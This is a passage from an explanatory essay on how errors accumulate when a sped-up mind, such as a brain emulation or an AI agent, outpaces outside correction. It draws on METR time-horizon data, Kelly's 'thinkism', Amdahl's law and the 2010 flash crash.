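The experiments on speed support the earlier argument that a mind doing the same steps on the same inputs makes the same mistakes, only sooner. They can't show whether a person would keep the same habits after a speed-up. A language model does nothing between messages, so it can't get bored waiting for a slow reply. In this respect it is like an emulation whose operator pauses it between beads.

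In the diagnosis results, the models answered early even though they had no tedious wait and no penalty for asking to see more. Pausing an emulation could remove its impatience, but it might still have a habit of answering with whatever evidence it has. The strength of that habit would depend on the person. Models learn theirs from training on text and from the answers that their developers reward, so we can't use the models' percentages to estimate how often a human-like mind would answer too soon.

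The lengths at which models start to overthink are even less useful as a guide to people. Eight thousand tokens is about 6,400 words, which would take a person about forty minutes to say aloud. A model's weights stay fixed while it reasons, and everything it has written, including its mistakes, usually stays in its context. A person can sleep, forget a bad idea, learn a new method and come back to the problem. An emulation at k = 1,000 could do all of that in a few minutes of external time, though it could also get stuck in human ways that language models don't.

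## What happens when a mind thinks faster than the world can correct it?

A mind often learns of a mistake only from outside, when a test fails, a colleague objects or a patient gets worse. Speeding up the mind doesn't speed up those corrections, so a faster mind takes more steps between one correction and the next. Mistakes can then build up, even if the error rate per step is small and no higher than before.

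Suppose a programmer makes 100 decisions in a working day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and a colleague reviews the work every evening. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in n decisions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

A programmer who gets one decision in 1,000 wrong has a 9.5 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in the 100 decisions before a review. An emulation of the programmer running 100 times as fast (k = 100) makes 10,000 decisions before the same review. Its error rate per decision is the same, but it will make about ten mistakes, and its chance of making none is only one in 22,000.

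The work also becomes harder to review. A colleague who has time to check only 100 of the 10,000 decisions has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none of the ten mistakes. The emulation makes its first mistake after about 1,000 decisions on average, so some 9,000 later decisions could depend on it. Some mistakes, such as a misspelt comment, do no harm, but a wrong assumption about how a file stores dates could spoil most of the later work.

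### Checking one's own work

The emulation can spend some of its extra time looking for its own mistakes. If it catches 99 per cent of them, only one decision in 100,000 stays wrong, and the chance of at least one mistake in 10,000 decisions returns to about 9.5 per cent. To run no more risk between reviews than the original programmer, a mind running k times as fast can miss at most one in k of the mistakes the programmer would have left in.

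The emulation could reach that standard quickly by checking its work repeatedly. If each re-reading catches 90 per cent of the remaining mistakes, two re-readings catch 99 per cent and six catch all but one in a million. Even if it spent two-thirds of its time re-reading, it would still do 33 times as much new work as the human.

Re-reading can catch random errors but not systematic ones, such as those that come from a false belief. The table shows the chance that at least one mistake survives in 10,000 decisions if re-reading catches everything except systematic errors.

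| Share of mistakes that re-reading can't catch | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 99% |

These figures still treat the mistakes as independent. But a false belief might cause no mistakes for weeks and then twenty in an hour, so more days would pass without mistakes than the table implies, and the bad days would be worse.

Nobody knows how large this share is for a typical person. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, thinking again corrected only 11 to 15 per cent of wrong first answers, far below 99. But the participants had no way to test their answers, whereas a programmer can run the program and a mathematician can have software check every step of a proof. These checks don't depend on the person's false beliefs and run fast enough to keep up with an emulation, but historians have no similar way to test their conclusions.

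Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* describes the same division in software testing. Internal faults in a fast program soon show up, but those that depend on people or surroundings can still take a long time to appear.

Learning from mistakes depends on outside correction. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews research on expertise and concludes that people who practise without feedback may repeat the same mistakes. Chess masters and weather forecasters become very good because they soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts often never find out and benefit much less from experience. At k = 1,000, an emulated chess player could play a four-hour game against another emulation in about fourteen seconds and learn from the result, but an emulated analyst would have to wait as long as anyone else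 to see whether a government fell.

### How AI agents fail on longer tasks

We can test this arithmetic on AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, on this scale, at which it should succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. The same agent should therefore have the same horizon on a faster chip.

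Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model could explain METR's early results. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success rate on a task of length t is

2^(−t/T)

where T is its time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 71 per cent of one-hour tasks and 25 per cent of four-hour tasks. This is the programmer's sum again, with minutes in place of decisions.

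Ord withdrew the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) after seeing a new analysis of the data. The revised formula is 2^(−(t/T)^β), where β is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. β was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to an agent and a person, each with a two-hour horizon.

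| Failure rate | 12-minute task | 2-hour task | 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (β = 1) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| AI agents (β = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| People (β = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

So the simple sum underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. Very high reliability is especially hard to predict. With a two-hour horizon, the revised formula gives 99 per cent success only on tasks of up to about six seconds, while another curve that fits the data slightly better puts the limit at about two minutes.

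The failure rate might fall because agents recover from early mistakes, or because an agent that has got a long way probably knows how to do the task. METR's results for GPT-5 support the second explanation. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin toss, all six would agree on only about 3 per cent of tasks. So many of the failures seem systematic, and letting the same model try again wouldn't fix them.

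As tasks get longer, people's success falls off more slowly than that of agents with the same horizon. This may be because people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, but nobody has established why. METR also reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go, whereas a person would write a little, test it and revise it, so they are not simply doing the same steps in less time.

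Agents' time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 figure could plausibly be anything from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR (2026) had more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but only to 31 out of 228. By May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

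The number of steps in a minute of human work also varies. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

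METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at these than at coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on code by automatically rewarding programs that work, but this is less easy when success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Like Sotala's chess masters and analysts, models seem to improve most where their answers can be quickly checked against something outside them.

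### A year alone in a day

Other people can catch mistakes that no automatic test would find, but they work at normal speed (k = 1). *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by the writer Gwern, explores this problem using a fictional room from the cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*, where k is 365. People inside can't leave early or send messages, and they have only what they brought with them.

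A researcher in the room might spend months reinventing something that is standard in another field, because nobody can tell her about it. Researchers normally explain and defend their ideas to others, and people seem to be worse at criticising their own ideas than other people's, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would suggest. Taking colleagues along would help, but a small group may lack the relevant expertise or talk itself into the same mistake, with no outsider to ask why they don't use the usual method.

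Gwern gives four reasons why an emulation would be better placed. It could communicate with the outside world, and switch to another task or slow down while waiting for a reply. It could rely on the world's power stations and factories instead of taking a year's supplies. It would have options that an ordinary person lacks. And it wouldn't age, so it could spend years on study that would take up much of a human life.

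Communication does the most to prevent mistakes, but it helps less as k grows. At k = 365, a colleague who takes ten minutes to answer an email keeps the emulation waiting two and a half days of its own time. If the colleague needs eight hours to read a draft, the wait is four months. An emulation that spends those months on the next stage of the project may base all of that work on a flaw the colleague is about to find.

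Colleagues running at the same speed could catch a sped-up mind's mistakes without delay, as long as they weren't copies of the same person. But they couldn't supply facts that nobody had yet discovered.

### Can thought replace experiments?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Researchers might simulate a cell at high speed, but they would still have to compare the simulation with real cells. In a later essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly added that experiments often produce contradictory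 data, so scientists have to do more of them.

Kelly argued against the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days, but accepted that such an AI could speed up science. If Kelly is right, a fast mind that replaces experiments with thought will also spend much of its time developing mistaken ideas that a test would have ruled out.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, accepts that experiments can hold a fast mind back. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* compares this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse reduces the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast overall. If thinking takes up a share f of a project and speeds up by a factor of k, the whole project speeds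 up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Amdahl's law, which engineers use to predict how much a faster component will speed up a computer, also applies to a sped-up mind. If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of a project, faster thinking can't make the whole project more than ten times faster.

But the supplement argues that a fast thinker could reduce the wait. It could run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests and separate their results afterwards. Engineers already fit as many experiments as they can into a space probe because sending another is expensive. Anissimov's *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, similarly suggests running experiments faster, more efficiently or in parallel, and choosing better ones. Anissimov thinks a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. An evenly sped-up person wouldn't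 be more intelligent, but would have much more time to plan each experiment.

Anissimov also argues that people often have all the evidence they need but fail to use it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology to make hot-air balloons, but apparently never thought of it. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information. However, they already knew what Napoleon looked like, and someone who had never seen his face could not have learned it from those pixels.

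Another of Anissimov's examples supports Kelly. The theory that matter consists of a few classical elements lasted thousands of years, until people began to do systematic science. At k = 1,000, a society of emulations that did no experiments could do two thousand years of such theorising in two years.

Yudkowsky made a bolder case for the power of thought earlier in 2008, in the short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, the stars begin to flicker, sending humanity one bit a second for a month and a half, and then stop flickering for ten years. The people, who include many more geniuses than we have, work out that the 4.2 million bits form a picture and try to infer the physics of the world it shows. They turn out to be living in a simulation run by dim, slow aliens, and they eventually outwit the aliens in what the aliens experience as three days.

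The moral of Yudkowsky's story is that even Einstein fell far short of using evidence efficiently. He claims in the story that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there is a limit, since one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Twenty bits could therefore single out at most one theory from about a million equally likely ones. People may well be nowhere near this limit, but speed alone wouldn't get them close to it, because a fast mind that never thought of the right theory couldn't use the evidence to choose it.

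The story also shows the limits of thinking without new data. After ten years of work by the world's best minds, two theories of the picture remain. One treats it as a view of objects in five dimensions, and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid that changes according to simple rules. When the stars start flickering again, the first 128 bits settle the question in just over two minutes.

### When is a little evidence enough?

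The physicists in the story keep both theories open to avoid drawing conclusions too early. They also show some students only the first 32 rows of the picture, and judge the students' theories by how well they predict the other 224. Nobody puts much trust in complicated theories fitted to the whole picture.

A fast mind needs such a rule more than a slow one. Suppose each wrong theory has a 1 per cent chance of fitting the existing evidence by luck. Someone who tries ten wrong theories before the next experiment has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one that fits. At k = 1,000, the same person could try 10,000, and about a hundred would fit. If the person accepted the first theory that fit, speed would make a mistake much more likely, even though each theory got the same amount of thought.

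Einstein's theory of gravity is a favourite example of how much thought can achieve with little evidence. The supplement argues that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how much the sun bends starlight, because the theory had already explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. But Einstein's first calculation of the bending, in 1911, gave only half the correct value. He corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, before anyone had measured the effect. More thought fixed the mistake, but anyone who had relied on the 1911 figure would have been wrong.

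Whether to wait depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much the delay would do. Suppose a mind is 90 per cent sure that a drug is safe, and a month's trial would settle the question. If releasing a dangerous drug does 100 units of harm and a month's delay does 5, the expected harm from releasing it now is 10, so it is better to wait. If the drug goes only to a few volunteers whom doctors can treat at once, a mistake might do 20 units of harm. The expected harm is then 2, less than the harm of the delay, so the mind has enough evidence to go ahead.

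The speed-up factor doesn't appear in this calculation. It matters only if the mind also counts the time it experiences while waiting, which at k = 1,000 would be more than eighty years. Sometimes the mind can avoid the choice, for example by building a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses turned out to be right, as the supplement suggests.

### Mistakes that spread before anyone can react

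Other people may have no such choice if a fast mind acts before they can respond. In a paper on time compression, the shrinking time a computation takes, Sandberg points out that nothing would change if everything sped up equally. The danger comes from differences in speed. Someone who steers a boat too slowly keeps overcorrecting, so the boat sways from side to side. The problem gets no worse if the boat and the steering both speed up, but if only the boat speeds up, the person steering may lose control.

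Sandberg describes several ways to lose control of a fast system. Its overseers may be unable to follow events or decide what to do in time. Its parts may each work well but behave badly together, or they may fail to coordinate. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that stops to check may lose to one that doesn't. In 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, fought forty years earlier. Checking the message would have taken too long, and once prices were moving, acting only on the truth was no longer profitable.

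Speed can also take away chances to change one's mind. A decision to use up a resource or publish a secret can't be reversed when better information arrives. Sandberg cites nuclear missiles, which take about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington but only five between Islamabad and Delhi. An adviser at k = 1,000 would have three and a half subjective days to consider a five-minute warning, which might prevent a terrible mistake. But the radar would produce no more evidence, and a president at k = 1 would still have only five minutes to hear the advice and decide.

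The flash crash of 6 May 2010 showed how fast errors can spread in American financial markets. According to a report by two regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a large investor used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought contracts and quickly sold them on to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

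Prices fell too quickly for most people to work out what was happening. In one 15-second period, the contracts lost 1.7 per cent of their value. Then the exchange's software paused trading in them for five seconds. Buyers came back, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to recover.

The pause worked partly because five seconds was a long time for the other participants' computers. But it covered only the futures contracts. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and some sold for a cent. Sandberg warns that automatic halts stop only the events their designers described in advance, and may give a false sense of security about everything else.

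The selling program followed a bad rule exactly, without arithmetic errors, and its speed gave people less time to notice. The crash shows that a fast system can do a lot of damage without making frequent errors. A sped-up human trader might have seen the price collapsing and stopped, so a human-like mind wouldn't necessarily make the same mistake.

The harm a mind does therefore depends on more than its accuracy. Suppose it would make r decisions an hour at ordinary speed, gets a share p of them wrong and does an amount of damage d with each mistake. If someone takes T hours to notice and stop it, the expected damage is

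p · r · k · T · d

A mind at k = 1,000 with a tenth of a person's error rate would do a hundred times as much damage as the person in the same T hours. If the checks also ran a thousand times faster, it would do a tenth as much damage as the person. The formula leaves out mistakes that cause further mistakes, as in the flash crash, so the real damage could be greater.

The damage per mistake depends on what people allow the mind to do before its work is checked. If the emulated programmer works on a private copy of a payment system, its ten mistakes a day may waste some work, but customers never see the ones that tests find before release. If it makes the same changes to the live system, all ten could affect customers before the evening review.
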